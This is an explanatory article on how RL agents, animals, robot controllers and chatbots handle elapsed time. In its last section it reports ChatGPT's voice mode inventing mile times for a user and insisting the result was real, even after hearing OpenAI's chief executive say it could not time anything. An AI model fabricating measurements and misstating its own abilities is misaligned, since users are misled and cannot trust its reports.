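Here *r* is the reward just received and *v̂(s′)* is the agent's current estimate of the value of the next state. If the robot falls over, no more rewards follow, so the target is just *r*. If the time limit ends the episode while the robot is still upright, the target also includes the rewards it could have earned by continuing.

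Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for steady hopping, with the discount factor γ at 0.99. Hopping forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points. In the middle of an episode, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the learning rule treats a time-out like a fall, the target at the last step is 1, although the robot is in the same pose and hopping just as well. The estimate settles somewhere between 1 and 100. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the target is 100 at the last step too.

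Pardo and colleagues report that an agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, which was the limit of the test. (Their detailed account of the experiment gives 300 steps for the training episodes.) In the gridworld, the same method led the agent to always head for the 50-point goal, which is right when there is no deadline. In another task, agents controlled a ball that pushed a cube to one target after another. They trained on 50-step episodes and were tested for 1,000 steps, and those using partial-episode bootstrapping did far better than those using standard PPO.

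These agents choose actions without any information about time, so the trained policy needs no clock. The training software counts the steps, stops the episode and records why it stopped, and the learning rule uses that record. The method depends on reasonable value estimates, because any error in the estimate of future reward goes directly into the learning target. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied positions, so that the agent gets some experience of what lies beyond the cut-off.

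The correction also helps agents that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large store could badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the slowdown in a gridworld with a 200-step limit, then showed that bootstrapping at time-outs made the size of the store almost irrelevant. They attribute the slowdown to old records of where time ran out, which become misleading because those places change as the agent's behaviour changes.

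Later researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time-outs improved performance significantly, especially in two simulated walking tasks where agents often reach the limit. But *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which drew on more than 250,000 experiments in five tasks, found no visible effect and concluded that bootstrapping isn't worth the effort when the limit is large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between a time-out and a true ending the most consequential implementation detail.

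Episode length probably explains some of this disagreement. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 300 steps away for about 5%. A false ending therefore mainly distorts the last hundred steps or so, which is a tenth of a 1,000-step episode but half of a 200-step one. The large study used limits of 1,000 steps and gives that as the likely reason for its result. Episode length can't be the whole explanation, because the walking tasks in *Learning to Locomote* had the same default limit.

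### What the software now records

Much of this research uses Gym or its successor Gymnasium, software that connects learning programs to simulated tasks. Older versions of Gym sent the same signal, "done", whether a simulated robot had fallen over or the time had run out. A separate field gave the reason, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for tutorials on one popular learning method handled time-outs correctly, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software.

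Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" for an ending that is part of the task and "truncated" for a cut-off from outside it. The developers considered changes that would have let old programs keep running, but rejected them because those programs would have continued to ignore the difference without any warning. A time limit counts as termination if it is built into the task, and Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* states that the agent must then have the time remaining in its input. Gymnasium includes an add-on that supplies the current step.

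*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time-outs as standard practice for methods that reuse old experience. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU code, builds the distinction between time-outs and true endings into its basic calculations.

Time-outs are still easy to mishandle. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) wanted to train legged robots with a method that stores and reuses experience, which had repeatedly done worse than PPO when thousands of simulations ran at once. One cause was that learning programs treated time-outs as failures. Also, the simulator reset each robot immediately after a time-out, so the next observation came from the start of a new episode and couldn't be used to estimate the value of continuing the old one. They changed the software to save the last observation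 before the reset. With this and three other main changes, the method matched PPO on seven kinds of robot, though this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing the time-outs.

Other researchers have kept the time remaining as an input and made it adjustable. According to *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026), Jia and Chen (2026) trained robots to handle objects this way, so that the finished policy can work at a different pace without retraining.

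Changing how the ending is labelled doesn't help if the limit stops every attempt before it can earn any reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this problem in an exercise that used reinforcement learning to train a language model. A cap of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so every answer failed the check and the model had nothing to learn from. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers ran over, and the average reward rose to 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3.

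## Agents and animals that measure intervals

An agent with no clock can measure an interval by keeping a count, as in the Last Moment problem with a fixed limit. Some trained agents measure intervals without a stored count. Psychologists disagree about what a bird has to remember to act as though it knows how long ago it buried a worm.

### Copying an interval with and without memory

Deverett and colleagues took their task from experiments on humans and monkeys. The agent views a screen and moves its gaze in small steps. It first looks at a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere. A red cue flashes, and after a delay a yellow one flashes. The agent then has to wait for the same length of time before looking at the target. It earns a reward if its wait matches the delay closely enough.

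The delay has ten possible lengths, from 10 to 100 frames (167 to 1,667 milliseconds). The right action on any frame depends on the length of the delay and of the wait so far. The screen shows neither, so the task requires tracking elapsed time.

One of the two agents had an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network that can hold information over many steps. Like Elman's network, it carried its internal activity from one frame to the next. The other agent had no memory and chose each eye movement from the current frame alone.

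The agent with memory was almost perfectly accurate. It also copied intervals that were not in its training, including some outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule rather than ten separate lengths. The agent without memory learned more slowly. Its waits varied more, it made the shortest intervals too long and the longest too short, and it did worse on new lengths. Even so, its waits were surprisingly close to the right length on average, given that it couldn't remember the red flash.

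To see how the first agent measured the interval, Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of its 128 memory units as a single number. The number rose steadily after the red cue and began to fall when the yellow cue flashed. Like sand in an hourglass turned over at the yellow flash, it took as long to return to its starting value as had passed between the two cues.

The second agent timed the interval with its gaze. After the red cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path, and at the yellow cue it turned onto another path that led to the target. The longer the delay, the further the gaze moved along the first path and the further it then had to go on the second. A person could time an interval in the same way by walking away from a wall at a steady pace and then walking back.

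Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy". In biology, stigmergy means coordinating through changes to the surroundings, as ants do when they leave a scent trail for other ants. Here the agent leaves the information for itself. Deverett and colleagues compare this with rats that learned to time an interval and developed a fixed routine of movements that filled it. They suggest that animals and artificial agents may arrive at similar solutions because they face similar constraints. That is possible, but unlike a rat, the agent had to rely on an outside clock because it had no memory.

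A clock made of behaviour works only while the surroundings show how far the behaviour has gone. Deverett and colleagues didn't test the second agent on a screen that hid the position of its gaze, but its design makes the result predictable. If every frame looked the same, the agent would have the same chance *p* of ending its wait on each one. The average wait and its standard deviation (a measure of spread) would be

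$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{p}$$

To wait 50 frames on average, the agent would need a probability *p* of 0.02 of ending its wait on each frame, which gives a standard deviation of 49.5 frames. It would stop within 8 frames of the 50-frame target only about 13% of the time. It also couldn't wait longer after a longer delay, because nothing it saw would show how long the delay had been.

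### A clock that runs on a blank screen

An agent that keeps time internally should cope better when its visual input disappears. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, tested this with an agent that watched a video one frame at a time and had to mark every fourth frame. It gained a point for each correct mark and lost one for each wrong or missed mark, so it could earn at most 5 points in a 20-frame episode.

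The agent learned the task, and many of its LSTM units developed a four-frame rhythm. The units that most influenced the decision to mark peaked on the fourth frame. The agent still scored 5.00 when the video was replaced with a blank one. It did slightly worse on other videos and scored 4.35 on a sequence of random frames, so busy images disrupted its timing more than a blank video did.

The picture did matter during training, since agents trained from the start on blank, still or random frames failed to learn the task. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs coherent video to develop its clock but not to run it. They compare this loosely to daily rhythms in living things, which evolved under a cycle of light and dark but in some species continue in constant darkness.

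The intervals in this study were only two to five frames long, and the agent, like Elman's network, counts steps and not seconds.

### Memory that works at different speeds

The length of an interval can affect how easily a network learns it. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, tried to remove this dependence with a memory based on a model from neuroscience. Its first layer consists of units that fade at different rates:

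$$F_{s,t} = e^{-s}F_{s,t-1} + f_t$$

Here *f* is the input at step *t*, and *F* is the activity of the unit with fading rate *s*. At each step, the unit keeps a fixed fraction of its activity and adds the new input. If an event gives the unit an activity of *A*, its activity *n* steps later is *A* × *e*<sup>−*sn*</sup>.

The activity of a single fading unit isn't enough to tell how long ago an event happened, because a strong event long ago can leave the same activity as a weak, recent one. Two units that fade at different rates can resolve this ambiguity. If the event affects both equally, dividing one activity by the other cancels the event's strength, *A*, and leaves a number that depends only on the elapsed time, *n*.

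Kabir and colleagues' second layer combines the fading units so that each of its outputs peaks at a different time after an event. In their main version, eight peaks range from 1 to 1,000 steps after the event. Each comes about 2.7 times later than the one before and is proportionally wider. If everything in the environment takes twice as long, the same pattern of activity shifts toward the outputs that peak later.

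In one task, an agent in a maze had to turn one way after a short interval and the other way after a long one. The intervals lasted 30 to 48 steps at one scale and 300 to 480 at another. Agents with the new memory learned at about the same speed at every scale, while the speed of LSTM agents varied with the scale. In a version with realistic 3D images, the LSTM agents didn't learn the task.

Kabir and colleagues also trained agents on a simplified version of the copying task. After 100,000 trials, average accuracy over the ten trained lengths was about 85% with the new memory and 29% with an LSTM, which did well only on the shortest. Deverett and colleagues' LSTM agent mastered a similar task, so the LSTM probably just learns more slowly, and Kabir and colleagues accept that longer training might close the gap. The new memory also did poorly on an untrained interval of 15 steps, with only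 20% accuracy.

These agents learned from input that was blank except for brief pulses at the start and end of the interval. Learning to time therefore doesn't always require a moving picture, even if Pednekar and colleagues' agents needed one for their task.

Kabir and colleagues then added layers that ignore where along the row the pattern appears. An agent trained at one speed performed perfectly, with no further training, when the whole environment ran two or four times slower. But those layers discard the absolute length of the interval. Suppose the short intervals are 30 to 36 steps and the long ones 40 to 48. At half speed, a short interval might last 70 steps, and the agent would still call it short. That is correct if the boundary between short and long doubles too. It would be a mistake when timing doses of a medicine that must be given four hours apart, however slowly the ward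 is working. The method also works only within the range of times the designers build in, and it becomes less reliable near the ends of that range.

### An oven with a hidden timer

*Chronocooked*, a set of test tasks published in August 2026 by Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, shows that a task can involve a hidden interval without requiring the agent to measure it. In the first task, an agent in a small simulated kitchen puts an onion in an oven, waits for it to become soup and delivers the soup. Cooking takes between 4 and 24 steps, depending on the version, and nothing in the kitchen shows how much time has passed. If the agent tries to take the soup too early, nothing happens, so it can keep trying until the soup is ready.

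The researchers recorded when each agent began the unbroken run of attempts that ended in getting the soup. Recurrent agents with large memories waited until near the end of the cooking time, and waited longer when cooking took longer. The agent without memory started trying almost immediately and kept trying until the oven released the soup.

The second strategy is better here because attempts carry no penalty. An agent that keeps trying gets the soup as soon as it's ready, whatever the cooking time. Knowing the time therefore doesn't help in this task, even though success depends on an interval having passed. The recurrent agents learned to track the interval anyway, so finding a clock inside a network doesn't show that the task required one.

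In a second task, the oven cooks for either a short or a long time, then signals that the soup is ready. The agent must deliver the soup to one counter if the cooking time was short and to another if it was long. It can't get the answer by repeatedly trying the oven. The table includes a CTRNN, a recurrent network closer to biology than an LSTM.

| Agent | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of those, runs that sorted the times correctly |
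|---|---|---|
| No memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 125 memory units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 memory units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 125 memory units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 memory units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The agent without memory did far worse here than its counterpart in Deverett and colleagues' task, probably because it had to collect the soup from the oven before delivering it. If its position in the kitchen had recorded the elapsed time, going to the oven would have erased the record. Deverett and colleagues' agent, which moved its gaze, never had to return to a fixed point between measuring the interval and using it.

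Another task fits this explanation. The agent had to take the soup out within a set window and earned less if it was early or late. It could go straight from its timing movements to taking the soup out, and the agent without memory succeeded. When that agent had to take the soup out at the exact step, only one of its runs succeeded.

The recurrent agents also sorted cooking times they hadn't seen in training. Their answers changed gradually from "short" to "long" as the time increased, as people's do, but the change came at a shorter time than it typically does for people. When the ovens started at different times, the agents succeeded at about 79% of the timing tasks with two ovens and about 25% with three.

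Pednekar and colleagues trained each model only four times per setting. They compared the agents' results with published results from other timing experiments, because no one has yet tested people on the kitchen tasks. Time also passed in discrete steps for the agents.

### Jays, worms and peanuts

Scrub jays hide food and return for it later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) used this habit to test whether the birds could remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. The jays prefer fresh wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms rot and the peanuts don't. One group of birds first learned that worms are still good after 4 hours but inedible after 124.

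In each test, a bird hid one food in one half of a tray of sand, then hid the other food in the other half 120 hours later. Four hours after that, the bird could search the whole tray. By then the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the bird hid first. Before the search, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't rely on sight or smell.

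When the worms were 4 hours old, 80% of this group looked first on the worm side. When they were 124 hours old, every bird looked first on the peanut side. For a second group, the researchers replaced the old worms with fresh ones before each search. These birds looked first for worms after both delays, which shows that jays don't simply forget worms within 124 hours. The samples were small, and the 80% seems to have been four birds out of five.

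Birds in the first group could also have chosen correctly without measuring the hours. In both tests, their better side was the one they had filled most recently, so they could have relied on the order of events or on how familiar each side seemed. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, later experiments established that the jays did not rely on relative familiarity. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) used data from a previously unpublished study to replicate the earlier findings and address other possible explanations.

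The "when" is the disputed part of the result. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that ordinary learned associations can explain how an animal knows what is where, as when a rat learns to press one lever for water and another for food.

A fading memory could supply the "when" without recording the time. If memories weaken steadily, their strength can indicate how much time has passed, like one of the fading units in Kabir and colleagues' network. A jay could learn to dig for worms when its memory of hiding them is strong and for peanuts when that memory is weak. The behavior of the birds that always found fresh worms is consistent with this explanation, because they never had any reason to treat a weak memory as a sign that the worms had spoiled.

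The 2024 review *Why might animals remember?* describes two findings that make the simplest version of this explanation less likely. Jays can learn to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one, so a weaker memory doesn't just make them less inclined to search. They also change their predictions about hidden food after discovering that other food of the same kind has rotted at an unexpected rate. A bird with only a fading memory trace could still do both if it could relearn what each strength of memory means. The findings therefore show that jays use elapsed time flexibly, but they don't show how jays keep track of it.

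### Keeping up with the present or thinking about the past

In *Thinking in and about time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2018) argue that an animal can deal with change without being able to think about time. They distinguish a "temporal updating system", which maintains a model of how things are now and changes it as new information comes in, from a "temporal reasoning system", which also represents how things were or will be. They claim that animals have only the updating system, young children start with only that system, and adults use both.

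An updating system replaces old information with new, so it represents only the present, while a reasoning system keeps the old information and records the time of each entry.

A jay could pass Clayton and Dickinson's test using only a model of the present that it updates as things change. The model would at first include good worms on the left. Something that changes with elapsed time, such as a fading memory, would eventually cause the jay to update that entry from good worms to bad ones. The jay would then search for peanuts without ever representing the hiding of the worms as a past event.

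The two systems give different results when information arrives out of order. Suppose you find a biscuit tin empty at noon, and an hour later you find a note, written at nine that morning, saying the tin is full. A system that always records whatever it learned last will now record the tin as full. To recognize that the note is out of date, you have to represent nine o'clock and noon as different times and put them in order. Software assistants have the same problem with stale information. The 1998 experiment didn't test this, because each bird hid the food itself and so learned of the events in the order they happened.

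In one of the 33 published commentaries on Hoerl and McCormack's article, Melnikoff and Bargh (2019) argue that humans have a single system that becomes capable of representing time. Hoerl and McCormack had pointed to people's apparently contradictory beliefs about time as a sign of two systems, but Melnikoff and Bargh reply that one system can hold contradictory beliefs. The dispute is mainly about how the human mind is built. Even if Melnikoff and Bargh are right, an animal's system might never develop the ability to represent time, so Hoerl and McCormack's claim about animals could still be true.

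Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani (2019) find the distinction between updating and reasoning useful, but question whether the two processes use different mental representations and whether they are the only ones involved. If both use the same representations, finding such a representation in a brain or a network wouldn't show whether the system was keeping its model current or thinking about the past.

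Peterson (2019) and two co-authors object that "systems" is too vague and that Hoerl and McCormack's theory should specify computational processes. They add that it leaves out the subjective experience of time. The theory's distinction can withstand the vagueness objection if it marks a difference in what a system can do, as the biscuit tin suggests, but the theory would still need to explain how each ability works.

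The trained agents are useful evidence because researchers can inspect how they measure intervals. The rising and falling activity in Deverett and colleagues' first agent represents elapsed time in a modest sense, as does the second agent's gaze. But the first agent's activity returns to its starting level once the agent has copied the interval, so it keeps no record of when that interval happened or which interval came before it. The agent can therefore time an interval almost perfectly without representing it as an event in the past.

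## Robots: following a path by the clock or by position

A robot arm can reach for a cup by acting on where its hand is now, without measuring how much time has passed. Engineers sometimes remove time from this kind of robot's controller because a robot that follows a clock can move dangerously after a delay.

### An arm held back for two seconds

Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand 60 cm in a straight line at 10 cm per second. The robot can store this movement as a list of times and positions, with the hand at 10 cm after one second, 20 cm after two, and so on. Or it can store a rule that sets the next motion based on the hand's current position. In this case, the hand moves forward at 10 cm per second whenever it is short of 60 cm.

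The two versions move the hand identically until something interferes. Suppose someone grabs the arm after two seconds, at 20 cm, and lets go two seconds later. By then, the clock-based version's target has moved on to 40 cm. The motors typically pull harder as the gap between hand and target grows, so they strain against the person and then make the hand jump forward on release. The position-based rule still gives 10 cm per second at 20 cm, so the hand continues at its earlier speed and arrives after eight seconds instead of six.

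The jump can be violent. In *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (2013), Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues simulated a simple controller whose acceleration was 1,000 times the gap plus 125 times the difference in speed. With those settings, a 20 cm gap would call for more than 20 times the acceleration of gravity.

Such delays are common in robotics. In *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011) mention robots that stop because an object is in the way or an operator has to clear the workspace. A clock-based controller then needs an extra method to work out where it should resume in its schedule, and they write that a good method is hard to find and depends heavily on the task.

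If arriving late doesn't matter, knowing the time doesn't help with this movement, because the position already determines the right action. The clock-based version uses time to estimate how far the arm has moved along the path, which works only while the arm keeps to schedule.

### Replacing the clock with a phase

Ijspeert and colleagues' method, dynamic movement primitives, replaces time with a "phase". This is a number, *x*, that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the movement goes on:

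$$\tau \dot{x} = -\alpha_x x$$

Here *ẋ* is the rate at which *x* changes, *α<sub>x</sub>* is a positive constant and *τ* sets the speed of the movement. Doubling *τ* makes the movement take twice as long without changing the shape of the path.

A second equation controls the hand as if a damped spring were pulling it towards the goal, with an extra push that depends on *x*. This push gives the path its shape, and researchers fit it to a recorded human movement. The push fades as *x* approaches 0, so the spring alone brings the hand to the goal.

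If nothing disturbs it, *x* is a clock in all but name, since anyone could calculate the elapsed time from it. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard call it an implicit clock, and *Modular Robot Control with Motor Primitives* (2025) calls it an "internal clock". But engineers can change its speed during the movement. Ijspeert and colleagues did so with

$$\tau = 1 + 10{,}000\,e^2$$

where *e* is a smoothed measure of the gap between the planned and actual positions. Their simulated movement covered a distance of 1 unit. With no gap, *τ* is 1 and the phase runs at its normal speed. A gap of 0.01 units raises *τ* to 2, which halves the speed, and a gap of 0.1 raises it to 101, which almost stops the movement.

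In a simulated test, an object was blocked from 0.35 to 0.9 seconds into its movement. The phase slowed almost to a stop, while another term kept the planned position close to the blocked object. When the object was released, it resumed its movement roughly where it had left off. Without these corrections, the plan would have reached the goal while the object was still stuck.

The corrections take some design work. The survey *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2021) warns that the right way to stop the phase depends on the application, and that the hand may overshoot if the phase lasts too long. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Imitation Learning via Discrete and Rhythmic Primitive Composition* (2026) starts from the same phase equation.

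### Removing the phase as well

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's controller has no phase. It uses a learned function that takes the hand's position relative to the target and returns the hand's desired velocity. A person demonstrates the movement a few times, and the method fits the function to the recordings under mathematical constraints that guarantee the hand ends up at the target wherever it starts.

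An industrial arm learned from six demonstrations to put small blocks into a container. When the target moved 1.5 seconds after the start, the hand changed course at once. The controller produced less sensible movements far from the demonstrated paths. For example, when the hand started on the left of the container, it went around and approached from the right until the researchers added demonstrations from the left.

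A path that crosses itself causes a different problem. A hand drawing a loop passes through the crossing point twice and must leave in a different direction each time. The controller can't tell the two visits apart by position alone (another case of state aliasing), so it usually skips the loop. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard solved this by adding the hand's velocity to the input, since the hand arrives from a different direction each time. The humanoid robot iCub then learned a loop from five demonstrations, still without a clock. But if someone stopped the hand exactly at the crossing, its velocity would be zero on either visit, and the controller again couldn't tell them apart.

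A phase would also distinguish the two visits, and it adds only one number to the input, whereas velocity doubles the input's size. Ijspeert and colleagues used a humanoid robot with 30 joints, for which positions and velocities make 60 numbers. They accept that position-based controllers can represent more varied movements, but point out that these controllers need far more demonstration data. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard themselves suggest that engineers may prefer a time-dependent method for a movement that has to take a fixed amount of time.

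### Catching, drumming and moving together

A robot that follows a position-based rule to catch a ball can move its hand to the right place but get there at the wrong time. If the ball will arrive in 0.6 seconds and the rule would take 0.9, the hand has to move 1.5 times as fast. Engineers can keep the rule and multiply its speed by that factor, but the robot still has to estimate the remaining time from the ball's flight.

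Drumming to a beat also requires timing, because the position of the drumstick doesn't show when the next beat is due. Ijspeert and colleagues describe a robot arm that played one slow beat followed by two quick ones and had to match the slow beat to a metronome. For repeated movements, the phase cycles instead of fading, and its speed adjusts to the metronome. The arm synchronized with the metronome within two beats and stayed synchronized as the metronome sped up from one beat every 6.7 seconds to one every 2 seconds.

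Two arms carrying a tray have to stay level with each other, but they don't need to measure seconds. They can share a phase, as the joints of Ijspeert and colleagues' humanoid did, so that slowing the phase slows both arms together. If each joint had its own phase, the joints could drift out of sync. The arms could also stay level without a phase if each arm's controller received the other arm's position.

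### Walking with and without a clock

Walking is also rhythmic, and many learned walking controllers receive a clock signal. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), the signal comes from a counter that goes up by one each time the network runs, every 30 milliseconds. The network receives the count as the sine and cosine of an angle that completes one turn per cycle. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) explains that a single number running from 0 to 1 would instead jump back at the end of each cycle, which could make learning less smooth.

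Robots often need a clock signal because of how they are trained. Researchers may reward a robot for lifting a foot during one part of the cycle and keeping it on the ground during the rest, so the same movement earns different rewards at different times. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020) therefore includes information about the cycle in the input. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023), without a clock, a humanoid rewarded only for imitating a reference walk failed to learn, and training for two other gaits was much slower.

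In *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators*, Zhang, Heim and colleagues (2024) tested a controller for a simulated four-legged robot. Each leg had its own phase, which indicated roughly when the foot should be in the air. To separate the effects of three components, they removed them in various combinations: the phases in the controller's input, the reward for moving in time with the phases, and the feedback that adjusted each phase to the force on its foot. They trained ten controllers for each combination.

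Only controllers trained with both the phase input and the phase reward consistently used all four legs. The others often dragged a foot or held one in the air. When the researchers suddenly shoved robots running at 3 metres per second, those trained with all three parts fell least often. The reward improved stability more than the input did, even for robots that had no access to the phase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward discourages dragging feet even when the robot can't predict it. Controllers without the phase input also had a rhythm, moving their legs at about four cycles per second at this speed.

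van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, trained the humanoid Digit to stand and walk with no clock input. They argue that a fixed rhythm may get in the way when a robot has to take an unplanned step to recover from a push. With rewards only for following commands, the robot hopped on both feet. They therefore added a reward for having just one foot on the ground, with a grace period of 0.2 seconds.

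Another reward discouraged very short steps. Each time a foot landed, the robot gained one point for every second the foot had been in the air, minus 0.4 points, so it lost points for steps shorter than 0.4 seconds. With the finished controller, the robot withstood a sideways push of 150 newtons lasting half a second. Walking therefore doesn't require a clock input, but the training software measured time to calculate these rewards, and the network had an LSTM memory in which it could have kept its own rhythm.

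Without such a reward, a robot may take tiny steps. In *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), a controller without the clock signal shuffled its feet rapidly. That controller was also trained with a different reward from the one with the clock, so comparing the two can't show how much the missing clock mattered.

A compromise is to let the controller adjust its own clock, as in *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025). *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared an adjustable clock with a fixed one. The controller with the adjustable clock learned to shorten the default two-second cycle and succeeded more often on very uneven ground, but it was significantly harder to use on the real robot.

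### The world moves while the model computes

All of these controllers rely on computation being fast enough to ignore, but large models are too slow for that. Some robots now use vision-language-action models, which have billions of parameters and turn camera images and instructions into movements. By the time the model produces an action, the image it worked from is out of date.

Engineers reduce the problem by having the model produce a "chunk" of many actions at once. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that plans one second of movement as 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each. With the usual method, the robot carries out 25 of them and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. If computing and network delay total about 90 milliseconds, the robot stands still for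 roughly 15% of the time. Another 200 milliseconds of delay raises this to about 37%.

Computing the next chunk while the robot moves avoids the pause, but the new plan may not fit the old one. For example, the old plan might take the hand over an obstacle and the new one under it. Either would work, but switching halfway produces a sudden jerk, a problem that *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also describes. Averaging the plans could send the hand into the obstacle.

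Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, treats the new plan like a picture with a missing part. If computing the new plan will take six steps, the robot will carry out the next six actions of the old plan in the meantime, so the method keeps those fixed and the model fills in the rest to match. The remaining old actions also influence the new plan, but later ones have less influence, so the model can still respond to the latest image.

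They tested the method on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. The trials took 28 hours of robot time. The main measure was the share of the task completed per unit of time.

| Added delay | Total delay in steps | Pausing between chunks | Averaging overlapping plans | Real-time chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
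| None | About 6 | Worked | Worked | Best score |
| 100 ms | About 11 | Slower | Shook until the robot's safety stop triggered | Best score, no decline |
| 200 ms | About 16 | Slower still | Shook until the robot's safety stop triggered | Best score, no decline |

The advantage was statistically significant only with the added delays. Even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, real-time chunking completed tasks faster than the pausing method, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. The pausing method often reached a similar final score because most tasks allowed the robot to try again. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in striking the match, which the robot could try only once.

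Pausing works only if the situation doesn't change in the meantime. These robot arms can hold their position, but Black and colleagues also used 12 simulated tasks, such as throwing and balancing, in which the controller sets forces and can't simply hold a position. Real-time chunking handled delay best in those tasks too, and its lead over the alternatives grew as the delay increased.

Later researchers have tried to train the model to join plans smoothly. Black and three other researchers wrote a sequel, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), which is cited in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026). *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) also aims to train the model to continue the previous plan, whereas the original method steers the model's output as the robot runs.

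In the 2025 method, the surrounding software records how many steps each recent computation took, uses the largest number as its estimate of the next delay, and fixes that many actions in place. The model doesn't receive this estimate as an input. The method can handle delays of up to half a chunk, which is half a second for this robot. If a computation takes longer than estimated, the robot will already have carried out old actions that the new plan was free to change, so the switch may be less smooth.

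## Chatbots asked for the date or asked to time something

In a video that spread on TikTok in late March 2026, a user known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. About five seconds later he said he was back, and ChatGPT gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026). Husk objected that it had felt more like two seconds. ChatGPT assured him that the result was real, according to *ChatGPT nie ogarnia zegarka* from Spider's Web.

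An interviewer later showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* quotes him calling it "a known issue" and guessing that it would be "maybe another year before something like that works well". He explained that the voice model couldn't start a timer or keep track of time. Husk then played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which still claimed it could do so and gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for a second imaginary mile.

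Both figures are believable times for a mile, probably because a language model with no measurement still produces the kind of number that usually follows such a question. This can explain the episode without assuming, as Business Report concludes, that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to lie. Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s refusal to admit mistakes is getting out of hand* focuses on the chatbot's false claims about itself. These are a separate fault from the missing timer and should be easier to fix, because ChatGPT can correctly answer "I can't time you" without any information about time.

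Husk wanted ChatGPT to measure an interval, which is a different ability from knowing today's date or knowing when past events happened.

### Whether ChatGPT has a timer now

OpenAI replaced the model behind voice mode with GPT‑Live on 8 July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the new design helps the model to "maintain a better sense of time". This is plausible, because the older model worked in turns and replied only after the user stopped speaking, so it may not have received the length of a pause between turns. GPT‑Live processes sound continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak, listen or wait.

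Silence is therefore part of its input, and a longer silence makes the input longer. If the model made ten decisions a second, a silence of five seconds would be 50 steps, and one of 10 minutes and 12 seconds would be 6,120. A model could learn to distinguish these two silences by counting, as the recurrent networks in the interval experiments did.

OpenAI hasn't shown that GPT-Live does this, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT can now time a mile. The evaluations in the GPT-Live announcement cover the flow of conversation, scientific reasoning, web research and customer support, but not timing. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, doesn't list a timer and advises users to check answers to time-sensitive questions. The closest change listed for that summer in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) came on 21 August, when ChatGPT got "a better sense of your local time", which helps it tell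 the time of day but not measure elapsed time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October announce a newer voice model with more natural accents but don't mention a timer.

Other parts of the product do measure time. OpenAI limits subscribers on its Plus plan to three hours of voice conversation in any 24 hours, and charges some companies $0.05 a minute. Software around the model must count those minutes, whether or not the model receives the count.

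### Dates of past events

Language models can learn when past events happened because their training text is full of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for those dates inside Meta's Llama 2 models. They gave the models names of historical figures, titles of songs, films and books, and newspaper headlines, and recorded the internal activity each one produced. They fitted a weighted sum of that activity to the known dates. The same sum predicted dates for items they had left out of the fitting, so the activity encodes something like a timeline of events.

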